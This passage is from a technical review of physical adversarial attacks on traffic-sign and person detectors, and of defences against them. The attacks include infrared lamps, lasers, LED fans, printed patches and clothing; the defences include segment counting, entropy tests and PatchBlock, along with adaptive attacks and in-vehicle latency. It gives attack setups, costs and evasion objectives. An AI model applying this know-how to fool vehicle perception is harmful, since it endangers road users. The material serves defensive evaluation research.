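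PatchCleanser caused errors even when the attack failed. One of the stop-sign classifiers labelled all the attacked images correctly on its own, because the spot was too small to fool it. With PatchCleanser and the 9-pixel mask, it labelled none of them correctly, and PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 90% of them. The test is good evidence against masking parts of road signs, but it doesn't measure how much better the speckle detector is, because the team tested PatchCleanser on simulated attacks and the speckle detector on photographs.

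### A lamp and a printed film

Zimmer and colleagues shone a 12-watt infrared lamp at a traffic sign through a transparent film printed with dark squares that block the infrared light. To the camera, the sign looks normal where the squares block the light and reddish elsewhere. A program chooses where to place the squares on a 16 by 16 grid, and it can search for a pattern that produces a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit of 30 instead of 100. The equipment costs less than 50 US dollars.

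The team placed the lamp two metres from the sign and a parked camera four metres away along the road. They tried ten patterns in each of four scenarios where the attack was meant to change the label. In each scenario, all ten worked indoors and eight to ten worked outdoors. The team then drove past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away. The attack succeeded on 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the scenario and speed.

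The detector divides the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which PAD also uses, and flags the image if the number of segments exceeds a threshold. A clean sign has only a few shapes, such as its border, background and digits, while the projected squares break its surface into many small pieces. The method does not use colour, so it should depend less on the sensor than Sato and colleagues' colour mask.

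The table shows the results.

| | Parked | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Benign images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold, in segments | 22 | 9 |
| Benign images accepted | 100% | 96.63% |
| Attack success rate with the detector | 2.05% | 25.3% |
| F1 score | 99% | 85% |

Accepting 96.63% of 476 benign images means rejecting about 16. An attack success rate of 25.3% on 1,158 images means about 293 undetected attacks, which leaves 865 detected ones. The F1 score is then

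F1 = 2 × 865 / (2 × 865 + 16 + 293) ≈ 84.8%

This calculation counts every attack the detector missed as a success, and its result matches the reported 85%, so the reported attack success rate is evidently the share of attacked images that the detector missed, whether or not they fooled the victim model. The share of images that both fooled the model and went undetected is at most 25.3%, and probably somewhat lower, because the attack failed on some frames.

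### Why driving made detection harder

The share of attacks the detector missed was about 12 times as high in the driving test as in the parked test. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to distance. The parked camera was 4 to 9 metres from the sign in most tests, whereas the driving images include signs up to 30 metres away.

The lens has a focal length of 4.74 millimetres, and the sensor's pixels are 1.4 micrometres wide. Calculated roughly from these figures, a sign 60 centimetres across is about 510 pixels wide in the image at 4 metres and at most 68 pixels wide at 30 metres. Each projected square shrinks from about 32 pixels wide to about 4. Motion blur and video compression can merge squares that small, so the segmentation finds fewer of them.

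The threshold had to change for the same reason. If a distant attacked sign produces only 12 segments, a threshold of 22 misses it. Raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed attacks, so a threshold of 22 would have missed at least 25.3% of the attacked driving images. A threshold of 9 could cause false alarms on nearby clean signs, which show more detail. The team doesn't report results for either threshold on the other set of images.

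A vehicle approaching a sign meets both conditions within seconds, first at a distance and then up close. It could set the threshold according to the sign's width in pixels, which is already available from the crop. A designer would need enough benign images at each width to do this. The parked test had only 54 in total, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.4%.

Zimmer and colleagues also chose both thresholds using the images on which they measured the results, and they describe no separate test set. The results therefore show how well the best threshold separates these images, and performance on new images would probably be somewhat worse. The images used to choose the thresholds included attacked ones, but a carmaker would not know in advance which patterns an attacker might project.

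The driving test was less extensive than the number of images makes it look. One of the team's videos has 163 frames, so the 1,158 attacked images equal about seven videos of that length. Neighbouring frames are very similar, and the team filmed all the videos in one place over several hours, using its own signs.

The paper marks each threshold as the best by the equal-error criterion, under which the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks should be about equal. The two rates are roughly equal for the parked images (0% and 2%) but not for the driving images (3.4% and 25.3%). A lower threshold would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. Segment counts are whole numbers, so lowering the threshold from 9 to 8 could change both rates considerably.

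If most misses occur at a distance, they come when detection matters most. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop with gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared. The good results from the parked tests are for distances of 9 metres or less, where the car should already be slowing for a stop sign. Voting over frames, as in the tests by Kaur and colleagues, would not solve this, because the misses would tend to cluster in the early frames.

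### The comparison with smoothing

Zimmer and colleagues compared their detector with simpler defences. The table shows accuracy on benign images and the attack success rate for each.

| Defence | Test images | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simulated | 98.76% | 95.16% |
| Local median smoothing | Simulated | 96.56% | 61.77% |
| Non-local smoothing | Simulated | 95.35% | 67.72% |
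| Adversarial training | Simulated | 98.67% | 62.89% |
| Segment counting | Driving | 96.63% | 25.3% |

Smoothing alone left the attack success rate at 62% to 68%. Median smoothing worked much better against the small noise patches in Naseer and colleagues' tests. A median filter can remove a disturbance if most of the pixels in each neighbourhood are clean, but the infrared pattern covers the whole sign.

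The last row is not comparable with the others because the test conditions and the measures differ. The smoothing tests used simulated light in very dim surroundings of 10 lux, where the lamp has its strongest effect. The driving test took place outdoors, where the team had measured about 1,000 lux. Benign accuracy for smoothing is the share of clean signs that the model labels correctly, while for segment counting it is the share that the detector accepts. These results don't show whether segment counting would still do better if both defences ran on the same driving images.

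### A ring of infrared LEDs

Kühr and colleagues used a third kind of light, from infrared LEDs mounted on a fan 10 to 30 centimetres across and placed in front of the sign. When the fan spins fast enough, the camera records a bright disc or a pair of sectors in a single exposure, while people see only a nearly transparent fan. The attack needs longer exposures than cameras use in bright daylight, so it works at dawn or at night.

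The detector looks for the magenta tint that infrared light leaves around overexposed areas in images from the team's sensor:

1. It marks the pixels in which red, green and blue are all close to the maximum of 255.
2. It joins neighbouring marked pixels into regions and ignores the small ones.
3. It draws a box around each remaining region, with a margin.
4. In each colour channel, it counts how many pixels in the box are within the top five brightness levels present there.
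5. It reports an attack if the counts for red and blue are both higher than the count for green.

The detection rate varied widely between tests. It was 79.25% for a stop sign by day and 98.89% at night. For a speed-limit sign, it was 66.26% with a 10-centimetre display, 98.30% with a portable 15-centimetre version and 55.45% with a 20-centimetre one. Kühr and colleagues write that detection gets worse for smaller displays, but the largest of these three had the lowest rate. Differences in exposure may matter more, since the camera adjusts to the brightness of the display.

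The detector flagged two of about 27,000 benign images, or 0.007%. If that rate held on the road and one sign in 10,000 were attacked, about half of all alarms would be real. However, most of the images came from 30-second videos of the same few signs with the LEDs switched off, and at 30 frames per second, just 30 such videos would contain 27,000 frames. The detector can also raise an alarm only on an image with a large overexposed region, so its false-alarm rate depends on how much glare the benign images contain. The night tests included calibrated headlights, whose light reflects strongly off road signs.

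The team also drove towards a sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. The attack misled the victim model on 23% to 98% of the frames, depending on the model and the run. The published detection results do not show the driving test separately. In a test with a stationary camera, an infrared filter in front of the same sensor stopped the camera from recording the display, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero for both models.

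None of the three teams tested in full sunlight. Sato and colleagues' daytime recordings averaged 982 lux, and Zimmer and colleagues' outdoor tests about 1,000 lux, compared with roughly 100,000 lux in direct sun. Sunlight weakens these attacks, and Sato and colleagues estimate that their laser would need more than 500 milliwatts to work in strong sun. Glare could still cause false alarms in a detector that runs all day. A carmaker might avoid some of them by switching the infrared detectors off in bright light.

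### Whether a detector works on another team's attack

All three attacks use infrared light on road signs, but their detectors measure different things. The table includes both measured detection rates and inferences about the untested cases.

| Detector | Laser spot | Pattern from a lamp | Rotating LEDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle | 92–96% | Unlikely, no strong speckle | Unlikely, no strong speckle |
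| Segment count | Unlikely, few added shapes | 75–98% | Unlikely, few added shapes |
| Tint around overexposed areas | Only if the spot is overexposed and has the expected tint | Only if the sign is overexposed and has the expected tint | 55–99% |

Zimmer and colleagues did not test the speckle detector because Sato and colleagues' code was not available to them, but they ruled it out because light from their lamp is not coherent. An attacker can therefore avoid speckle detection by replacing the laser with a cheap lamp. Counting segments could miss a round laser spot, which adds perhaps one or two segments to a sign, too few to push an ordinary count above 22.

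A vehicle could run all three detectors, but their false alarms would add up if they occurred on different images. Just two of the false-alarm rates, for speckle at night and for segments while driving, total about 10% of benign images.

A defense can check whether the label stays the same from frame to frame without assuming anything about the light source. Many attacks work only intermittently, so the label flickers as the car approaches. Zimmer and colleagues argue that such a check would do little against their attack, though they did not run one. In their steadiest driving test, the victim model gave the chosen wrong label in 162 of 163 frames. The team attributes the one exception, an error rate of 0.6%, to motion blur. A check that tolerates a classifier's ordinary errors would have to accept this video too.

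That was their best result. In their other driving tests, the attack failed on up to a fifth of the frames, and Kühr and colleagues' attack failed on more than half against some models. A consistency check might catch those attacks if the failures were scattered along the approach. If they all occurred while the sign was still far away, the label would change once and then stay wrong, much as a clean sign's label changes once and then settles when the classifier first gets a clear view.

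## Tests against attackers who know the detector

If a detector relies on a fixed, published statistic, an attacker can look for a perturbation that fools the victim model and also keeps the statistic from crossing the detection threshold. Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection, because someone who buys the same car may be able to find the value by trial and error. Researchers have run such adaptive attacks mainly against patch defences, and mostly in digital tests.

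### Adding the statistic to the attack

An ordinary attack searches for the perturbation p that brings the victim model f closest to the wrong label y\* that the attacker wants. An adaptive attack adds a penalty for the region statistic S and minimises

E[ J( f(A(x, p)), y\* ) ] + λ E[ max(0, S(A(x, p)) − t) ]

Here A(x, p) is picture x with the perturbation p in it, J measures how far the model is from giving the label y\*, and E averages over many pictures. The penalty is zero while S is at or below the threshold t and grows as S rises above it. The weight λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes evading the detector relative to getting the label y\*, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary attack.

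Evading the detector and fooling the model usually conflict. A narrower beam covers less area, a smoother patch has fewer sharp edges and a dimmer spot has less contrast, which can make them harder to detect, but each may also fool the model less often. A weaker attack can still do more damage if it goes unnoticed. Suppose an ordinary attack fools the model on 80% of images and the detector flags 95% of images, while an adaptive attack fools the model on 20% and the detector flags 10%. If flags and errors are independent, the ordinary attack causes unflagged errors on 4% of images and the adaptive one on 18%. Evidence that evasion weakens an attack is therefore incomplete without the weakened attack's detection rate.

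### The defeat of gradient smoothing

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested two early defences, digital watermarking and gradient smoothing, against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the victim model and every preprocessing step. Gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, dims areas with many sharp brightness changes. The tests used the same victim models as the defences' original papers and allowed patches only in the corners of the image. The table shows the share of attacked ImageNet photographs that the defended models labelled correctly.

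| Defence | Attack designed against | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 pixels | 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | Victim model only | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing | Model and defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Victim model only | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Model and defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Attacks that ignored the defence gave roughly the published results, so a faulty copy of the defence does not explain the collapse. Naseer and colleagues had also claimed that their method withstood one type of white-box attack, but Chiang and colleagues used a different type, which included the smoothing step in its calculations.

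These figures measure accuracy after repair, and a detector that only raises an alarm might have done better. An alarm based on edges would miss a patch that defeats gradient smoothing by having few sharp edges, but it would catch one that keeps its sharp edges and still fools the model after smoothing has dimmed them. The accuracies don't show which kind of patch the attack produced. The attack was also digital and could compute a new patch for every photograph, whereas a sticker on a sign has to work from many distances and angles.

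According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), the failure of such defences inspired many certified defences. Chiang and colleagues proposed the first one for patches. It calculates the range of outputs the network could produce for any pixel values inside the patch, and certifies the label if no output in that range would change it.

Certified defences have been less accurate than Jedi against an ordinary patch. In tests on ImageNet by Tarchoun and colleagues, three certified defences achieved accuracies of 31% to 40%, while Jedi achieved 64%. These tests did not measure the main advantage of a certified defence, which is that a cleverer patch of the same size cannot push its accuracy below the certified level. But that level can be very low. In the same team's tests, one version of PatchCleanser had an accuracy of 57% on patched images and a certified accuracy of only 4.87%.

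### Patches with limited entropy

Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, meaning a wide mix of brightness levels, so the obvious way to evade it is to use a low-entropy patch. Tarchoun and colleagues ran two tests that they describe as adaptive. The first used natural-looking patches, and Jedi reversed up to 76% of the successful attacks. This was a mild test because the method used to make these patches does not aim for low entropy.

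The second test set an explicit limit on entropy. The program periodically paused its search for a patch to check the entropy and, if it was too high, merged similar colours until it fell below the limit. The team tried limits of 7 and 5 bits (the maximum is 8) on photographs from Pascal VOC. The patches with lower limits partly evaded Jedi, but the attack success rate fell from 64% without a limit to as little as 8%. The team concluded that a patch Jedi cannot detect is useless to an attacker.

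That conclusion is too strong. With Jedi running, ordinary patches still lowered the victim model's accuracy on Pascal VOC from 72.17% to 66.40%, a loss of 5.8 percentage points. If a low-entropy patch fools the model on 8% of the images it would otherwise label correctly, and Jedi repairs none of them, the loss is also 5.8 points (0.08 × 72.17). By this estimate, an attacker who knows about Jedi does about as well as one who doesn't. A limit between the two extremes might suit the attacker better, since the patch would keep more of its effect and still escape detection some of the time.

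The 8% is also the result of only one search method, and a better one might find stronger patches. Entropy does not change smoothly with the pixel values, so the program had to try colour changes at random. The entropy limit may also have been stricter than necessary, because it applied to the whole patch, whereas Jedi measures entropy in small windows, and a whole patch can have higher entropy than its parts. For example, if each half of a patch has 16 equally common grey levels and the halves share none, each half has 4 bits of entropy but the whole patch has 5.

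### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Most teams choose their own attacks and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 victim models to compute 94 patches, then pasted them into photographs from INRIA and COCO, another standard image collection. This produced 94,000 images. The attacks either hid people from the victim model or made it report objects that were not there.

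The team measured average precision for people, attack success rate, computing time and the overlap between each defence's mask and the real patch, but not a false-alarm rate. The table ranks the nine defences without certificates by average precision against hiding attacks. The last column gives each defence's lowest result across all combinations of victim model and attack.

| Defence | Approach | Mean average precision | Lowest |
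|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | Statistics of image regions | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| Gradient smoothing | Statistics of image regions | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| Adyolo | Trained patch detector | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| SAC | Trained segmentation | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Jedi | Statistics of image regions | 58.85% | 18.96% |
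| Z-Mask | Unusual network activations | 56.71% | 6.43% |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.23% | 11.98% |
| None | | 30.74% | |

PAD did almost as well as the best method on average but much worse in its worst case. Gradient smoothing beat Jedi by almost 13 points, but Tarchoun and colleagues had found Jedi better in their own end-to-end tests. Jedi has more settings to adjust, so common settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Gradient smoothing also did better than several newer defences, although Chiang's team had defeated it five years earlier. Its ranking in the table is based on attacks that did not take it into account.

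Locating the patch accurately was not enough to protect the model. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. Larger patches were easier to locate but did more harm, even with a defence. PAD often marked large areas of background, which suggests that a simple alarm based on its mask would produce many false positives.

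Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and at five light levels, for a total of 540 frames. PAD fell behind many of the other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. Gradient smoothing and NAPGuard still worked in the examples the team shows.

#### Natural-looking patches

Most defences helped little against natural-looking patches. PAD raised average precision by 9.67 points against GNAP, one such patch, and by 34.47 points against AdvPatch, an early printed design. SAC added 18.48 points against AdvPatch and none against GNAP.

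GNAP was a weaker attack, which explains part of the difference. It left the undefended model with an average precision of 73.48%, so no defence could have added more than 26.52 points. PAD recovered at least 36% of the loss for GNAP and at least 52% for AdvPatch, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures.

Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differed greatly from other patches when the two sets were compared using a neural network's features. A defence trained on typical patches would therefore have seen few examples like them. The two sets differed little in fine detail, although earlier studies had blamed a lack of it for missed detections. When the team retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on the new images, average precision rose by a mean of 15.09 points. NAPGuard's result for another natural-looking patch, DM-NAP, rose from 71.37% to 85.71%.

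This explanation fits trained networks better than fixed statistics. Gradient smoothing is not trained on examples, yet it barely helped against one natural-looking patch in tests by Jing and colleagues. A designer also cannot retrain a fixed formula on new patches, only change its threshold or replace it.

#### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

The team then designed attacks against individual defences and bypassed many of them. SAC was easy to bypass, and so was gradient smoothing once the attack favoured smooth patches. PAD was largely unaffected, and Jedi was relatively robust.

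PAD and Jedi seem to resist these attacks for different reasons. PAD includes the Segment Anything Model, which its team says makes it hard for an attacker's program to calculate how to improve the patch. This protection may not last, because digital watermarking also contains a step that blocks this calculation, and Chiang's team got round it with an approximation. Jedi is hard to evade because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the patch. If this trade-off is inherent in patches, a better search algorithm would not remove it, though Tarchoun's team acknowledges that this still needs a theoretical proof. In the benchmark, however, Jedi protected the victim model less well to begin with, so an attacker had less reason to evade it.

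### Adversarial clothes

An attacker can also defeat a defence by covering more of the target. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first tested this on a defence that limits unusually strong activations inside the victim model. With patches of the usual size, average precision was at least 53.01% with the defence and 37.30% without it. Against adaptive patches 1.5 times as wide and as high, the defence no longer helped.

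A person carrying a board that size would look odd, so the team used clothing instead. They computed a pattern for a three-dimensional model of a person, using 376 background pictures, then printed it on cloth and had a shirt and trousers made. They made four sets this way, each with a different target. One pattern targeted the undefended victim model, Faster R-CNN. Another targeted the model with adversarial training (training on attacked images), and a third targeted the model with the limit on activations. The fourth targeted all three versions together.

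Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle four metres from the camera. An attack succeeded on a frame if the model made no detection of a person in roughly the right place with a confidence of 50% or more. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames. The table shows the attack success rates for the undefended model and three defences based on image statistics. IDBD combines entropy with brightness gradients.

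| Defence | Clothes for undefended model | Clothes for adversarial training | Clothes for activation limit | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Gradient smoothing | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |

The fourth set of clothes succeeded on at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences Zhang and colleagues tested. The team did not optimise any of the clothes against gradient smoothing, IDBD or Jedi. An attacker may therefore not need to know which statistic a system uses, if a pattern that beats several other defences also beats that one. Clothes designed against the entropy methods might succeed even more often.

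For two of the four sets, the attack succeeded more often with Jedi than without it. Jedi may have painted over so much of the clothing that it helped hide the person. An alarm could still work, since a suspicious region covering a whole body should be easy to flag. The study measured only whether the model found the person, so it is strong evidence against repairing such images but much weaker evidence against flagging them.

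The digital tests overstated Jedi's performance. Against the fourth pattern, it had the highest average precision of the nine defences, though still only 17.24%. With real clothes, it ranked fifth. The team attributes the difference to the limited realism of the rendered images. In the digital test, SAC lowered average precision when clothing had harmless random patterns, from 88.52% without a defence to 48.46%.

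IDBD and Jedi worked better at short distances, while gradient smoothing worked better at longer ones, especially beyond six metres. Averaged over all viewing angles, the attack success rate stayed above 20% for every defence at every distance tested. At four metres, the rate was above 80% for every defence when the person faced the camera, and most defences did best when the person stood side-on and less of the pattern was visible.

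### Using more than one threshold

*SpaNN* shows why a detector could benefit from basing its decision on more than one number. It added one, two or four patches to each of 3,334 ImageNet photographs, then counted the regions in the clean and patched images whose entropy was at least a fraction β of the highest in the image. For some values of β, the counts for clean and patched images overlapped. An attacker who knew which β a detector used could aim for a normal count at that value, but the curve of counts across all values of β had a different shape in patched images.

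SpaNN applies this idea to the victim model's first layer. It marks the strongest activations at 20 thresholds, groups the marked points into clusters each time, and passes the number and spread of the clusters to a small network that gives a detection score. For the adaptive test, the team minimised

(1 − γ) × (loss for the victim model) + γ × (SpaNN's detection score)

where γ plays the same role as λ. They computed five patches for each of seven values of γ between 0 and 0.95 and pasted them into INRIA photographs. As γ increased and detection began to suffer, the patches lost their effect on the victim model faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them. This is the result a defender would want, although marking and clustering also make the search difficult, so a better search might narrow the difference.

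The same patches reduced Jedi's detection rate well below the rate reported in its own paper. Part of this drop may be harmless, because the comparison used a version of Jedi that flags an image when repairing it changes the model's output. If a patch fails to fool the model, the repair often leaves the output unchanged. This version was only 50.9% accurate on failed single-patch attacks and clean INRIA images. Its detection rate would therefore have fallen as the adaptive patches became less effective, even if they had been no better hidden.

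*Saliuitl* (Victorica, 2025), a follow-up method, also uses a range of thresholds and adds a repair step. Victorica describes it as robust to adaptive white-box attacks.

Two-step detectors could use several statistics in a similar way. The attacker would then face a penalty for each, and a perturbation that satisfies one might violate another. Gradient and entropy tests would both accept a plain, smooth sticker, so they work poorly together against it. Combining a test for high entropy with a test for large uniform areas leaves the attacker fewer options. In the clothes study, IDBD's combination of entropy and gradients did better than gradient smoothing alone on three sets of clothes but much worse on the fourth, so adding a statistic does not guarantee an improvement.

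### Attackers who use light

An attacker with a laser pointer can adjust far fewer values than one with a printed patch. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 adjustable values, while the beam simulated by Duan and colleagues has five. The attacker also cannot freely choose the beam's colour, because each pointer has a fixed wavelength. Having fewer values to adjust makes it harder to fool the victim model and evade the detector at the same time.

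The only available evidence that avoiding detection weakens an attack is indirect. In tests by Duan's team, a narrower beam fooled the victim model less often, and such a beam would also be less likely to exceed an area threshold.

The detection rates for real infrared light apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. Zimmer and colleagues, Kühr and colleagues, and the team behind the speckle detector all measured their rates on recordings of attacks they had built to fool the victim model. In their abstract, Chi and Msahli mention no attack designed to evade Laser Guard.

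Infrared attackers can also have more freedom than laser attackers. The 16 by 16 grid on the film used by Zimmer and colleagues allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns. Their detector counts segments, so an adaptive test would look for patterns that fool the victim model with fewer separate pieces. Kühr and colleagues describe the content of their rotating display as freely configurable, and the attacker can change it or trigger it at a chosen moment. Their detector depends on the tint around overexposed areas, so changing the shape of the content might not help the attacker evade it. Lowering the brightness might help, though it would weaken the attack somewhat.

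For a single laser beam, researchers could come close to testing every option. With intensity fixed, 20 values each for wavelength, angle, position and width give 160,000 beams. A program could draw each beam on a photograph of a sign and count those that fool the victim model and stay below the detector's threshold. The count would still depend on how realistic the simulated light is, but unlike the results of all the patch tests described here, it would not depend on how well the attacker searches.

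## Latency and false alarms in a vehicle

A camera recording 30 frames a second produces one every 33 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 0.46 metres in that time. A detector that takes longer than 33 milliseconds per frame must leave some frames untested or fall behind. Even a detector that keeps up delays the decision, so the car is closer to the sign when the result arrives.

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) made recordings with seven commercial driver-assistance systems. Their frame rates ranged from 24 to 60 per second, which leaves between 42 and 17 milliseconds per frame. The Tesla Model 3 in the study recorded 36 frames a second, or one every 28 milliseconds.

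### Measured running times

Laser Guard takes about 24 milliseconds to check an image for laser spots and 57 milliseconds to check it for beams, according to Chi and Msahli. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.33 metres during the spot check and 0.79 metres during the beam check. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so only the spot check finishes before the next frame. Either attack could occur, so a vehicle might need both checks. If they are separate and run one after the other, they take 81 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.1 metres. The times are averages for objects other than street signs, and the abstract does not give the processor or the image size.

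Solanki and colleagues describe their laser detector as real-time on a compact computer, but the published summary doesn't give the latency in milliseconds. The meaning of "real-time" depends on the camera and could be 17 milliseconds for one and 42 for another.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed simple filters and a diffusion model, a generative network that repairs an image in many small steps. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) timed a defence against adversarial patches on a laptop and on two small computers of a type common in robots and vehicles, the Jetson Orin and the cheaper Orin Nano.

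| Method | Processor | Image size in pixels | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filters | Not stated | Not stated | About 20 ms | 0.28 m |
| Laser Guard, spots | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | 24 ms | 0.33 m |
| Laser Guard, beams | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | 57 ms | 0.79 m |
| PatchBlock | Laptop | 224 × 224 | 74 ms | 1.0 m |
| PatchBlock | Jetson Orin | 224 × 224 | 204 ms | 2.8 m |
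| PatchBlock | Orin Nano | 224 × 224 | 318 ms | 4.4 m |
| ODDR | Probably Orin Nano | Probably 224 × 224 | 431 ms | 6.0 m |
| PatchBlock | Jetson Orin | 416 × 416 | 782 ms | 10.9 m |
| Jedi | Probably Orin Nano | Probably 224 × 224 | 1,133 ms | 15.7 m |
| Diffusion repair | Not stated | Not stated | 1–2 s | 14–28 m |

The entries for ODDR and Jedi come from a comparison in the PatchBlock paper that does not specify the computer used. PatchBlock's time in that comparison, 317 milliseconds, matches its results on the Orin Nano.

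The table omits PAD and Zimmer and colleagues' segment counter because both depend on the Segment Anything Model, whose running time varies with the version of the network and the number of points at which it checks for an object. The model is a large neural network, so segment counting is probably much slower than a brightness or colour test on the same computer. Anyone planning to use either detector in a vehicle would need to time it on the vehicle's own hardware.

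### A patch defence for small computers

PatchBlock is a faster relative of ODDR, which looks for unusual fragments of an image. It works as follows:

1. It cuts the image into chunks 50 pixels across.
2. It computes the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours.
3. An isolation forest gives each chunk an outlier score.
4. It marks the 1% of chunks with the highest scores.
5. It simplifies the marked chunks by singular value decomposition, keeping 85–90% of their information.

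Most of the time saved comes from the second step. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours, instead of with the whole image, cut this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on the laptop. If those figures are for the smaller image size, the step still takes up about four-fifths of the running time. The team also replaced the isolation forest's random splits with splits chosen to produce two groups with distant averages and little variation within each, which isolates an unusual chunk sooner.

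Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that chunks on a patch have abnormally high mutual information. This is consistent with PAD, which keeps the highest values, and with the idea that estimates from small windows mostly reflect entropy.

On the Jetson Orin, a patch reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs from 79.60% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock restored it to 67.95%. The accuracy of a vision transformer fell from 84.35% to 0.05%, and PatchBlock restored it to 78.10%. PatchBlock recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it seems to recover less than ODDR, which achieved 75.6% with ResNet-50 in the ODDR paper's own tests. The PatchBlock paper compares its running time with ODDR's, but not its accuracy.

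Some of the other results need caution. Against LaVAN patches, the vision transformer's accuracy with PatchBlock was about 73% on the laptop and the Orin but 83.20% on the Orin Nano. The team says its random samples of 1,000 photographs cause differences of around one percentage point between computers, which is too small to explain a gap of ten. In the test on INRIA, PatchBlock raised the detection of people from 14.28% to 92.86%. These percentages match 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have included as few as 14 people.

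PatchBlock also repairs images without raising an alarm. It marks a fixed share of every image, and the paper gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. According to the abstract, the loss of accuracy on clean images is minimal, but the tables do not list clean accuracy with PatchBlock switched on.

### Keeping up with the camera

A detector that takes 57 milliseconds per frame falls behind if it tests every frame from a camera that delivers one every 33 milliseconds. After one second, it has finished 17 frames and 12 or 13 are waiting. Its latest result is then about 0.4 seconds old, and the delay grows for as long as it runs.

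Testing only every second frame prevents this, because the detector then has 67 milliseconds for each test and never falls behind. The alarm is delayed, however, when a suspicious pattern first appears in a skipped frame. The next frame arrives 33 milliseconds later and the test takes another 57, so the alarm comes after 90 milliseconds, in which the vehicle travels 1.25 metres. Successive frames are usually nearly identical, so skipping some does little harm.

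A detector can also run alongside the victim model. ResNet-50 takes 61 milliseconds per image on the Jetson Orin, so a detector that needed 57 milliseconds on a separate processor would add no delay. This works only for detectors that just accept or reject the model's answer, because a method that repairs the image has to finish before the model can start on it.

PatchBlock avoids part of this problem by repairing images on the main processor while the graphics processor classifies earlier ones, but the slower stage still limits the frame rate. At 204 milliseconds per image, the Orin can repair about five frames a second unless it can work on several at once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues pass images on in batches of two to four because, they write, PatchBlock takes two to four times as long as the victim model, though in their own measurements it took between 2.1 and 5.5 times as long. Batching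 also adds a delay, since a camera at 30 frames a second needs 100 milliseconds after the first frame to deliver three more.

Testing only the part of the frame that contains the sign saves much more time. The Tesla camera's frames measure 1,280 by 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million pixels in total, and a sign crop 100 pixels square contains fewer than 1% of them. PatchBlock took 3.8 to 4.5 times as long when its images grew from 224 to 416 pixels across, which made the pixel count 3.4 times as large. If its running time kept growing at least in proportion to the pixel count, a full Tesla frame would take more than five seconds on the Orin.

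The vehicle has to detect a sign before it can crop it, and some attacks prevent detection, which leaves no crop to test. To catch these attacks, the vehicle could occasionally search the whole frame, or crop the places where a map shows a sign.

### A cheap test before a slow one

A cascade runs a fast test on every image and a slower one only on the images that the fast test flags. It raises an alarm if both tests flag the image. In an invented example, the fast test takes 2 milliseconds and flags 98% of attacked images and 10% of benign ones. The slow test takes 200 milliseconds and flags 90% and 3%. If their errors are independent, the cascade has

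detection rate = 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 88%

false-alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.3%

average time on benign images = 2 + 0.10 × 200 = 22 ms

The slow test alone would have a slightly higher detection rate but ten times as many false alarms, and it would take nine times as long on average.

However, the two tests' errors are unlikely to be independent. If glare causes false alarms in both, the images that the fast test flags are the ones most likely to cause false alarms in the slow test. In the worst case, the fast test flags every image that causes a false alarm in the slow test, and the cascade's false-alarm rate is 3%, the same as without the fast test. The cascade detects between 88% and 90% of attacks however dependent the errors are, because the slow test alone misses 10% and the two tests together miss at most 12%.

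The average time can also understate the delay. During a drive into low sun, the fast test might flag every frame, and each would then take 202 milliseconds, or six frame intervals. An attacker could cause the same delay by shining an ordinary lamp at the camera. A vehicle therefore needs a rule for frames that the slow test cannot check in time.

A detector can also serve as the fast stage before a repair method, limiting the damage that repair does to clean images. Chen and colleagues measured how well a model from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, estimated the distance to the car ahead. Random noise hardly affected it, with an average error of 0.14 metres for cars 60 to 80 metres away. The average error became −24.18 metres with a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, and −5.27 metres with diffusion repair. A negative error means that the model placed the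 car too close, which could make the vehicle brake for no reason. If the vehicle repaired only flagged images, a detector with a 3.4% false-alarm rate would confine this damage to 3.4% of clean images.

### Removing laser light before it reaches the sensor

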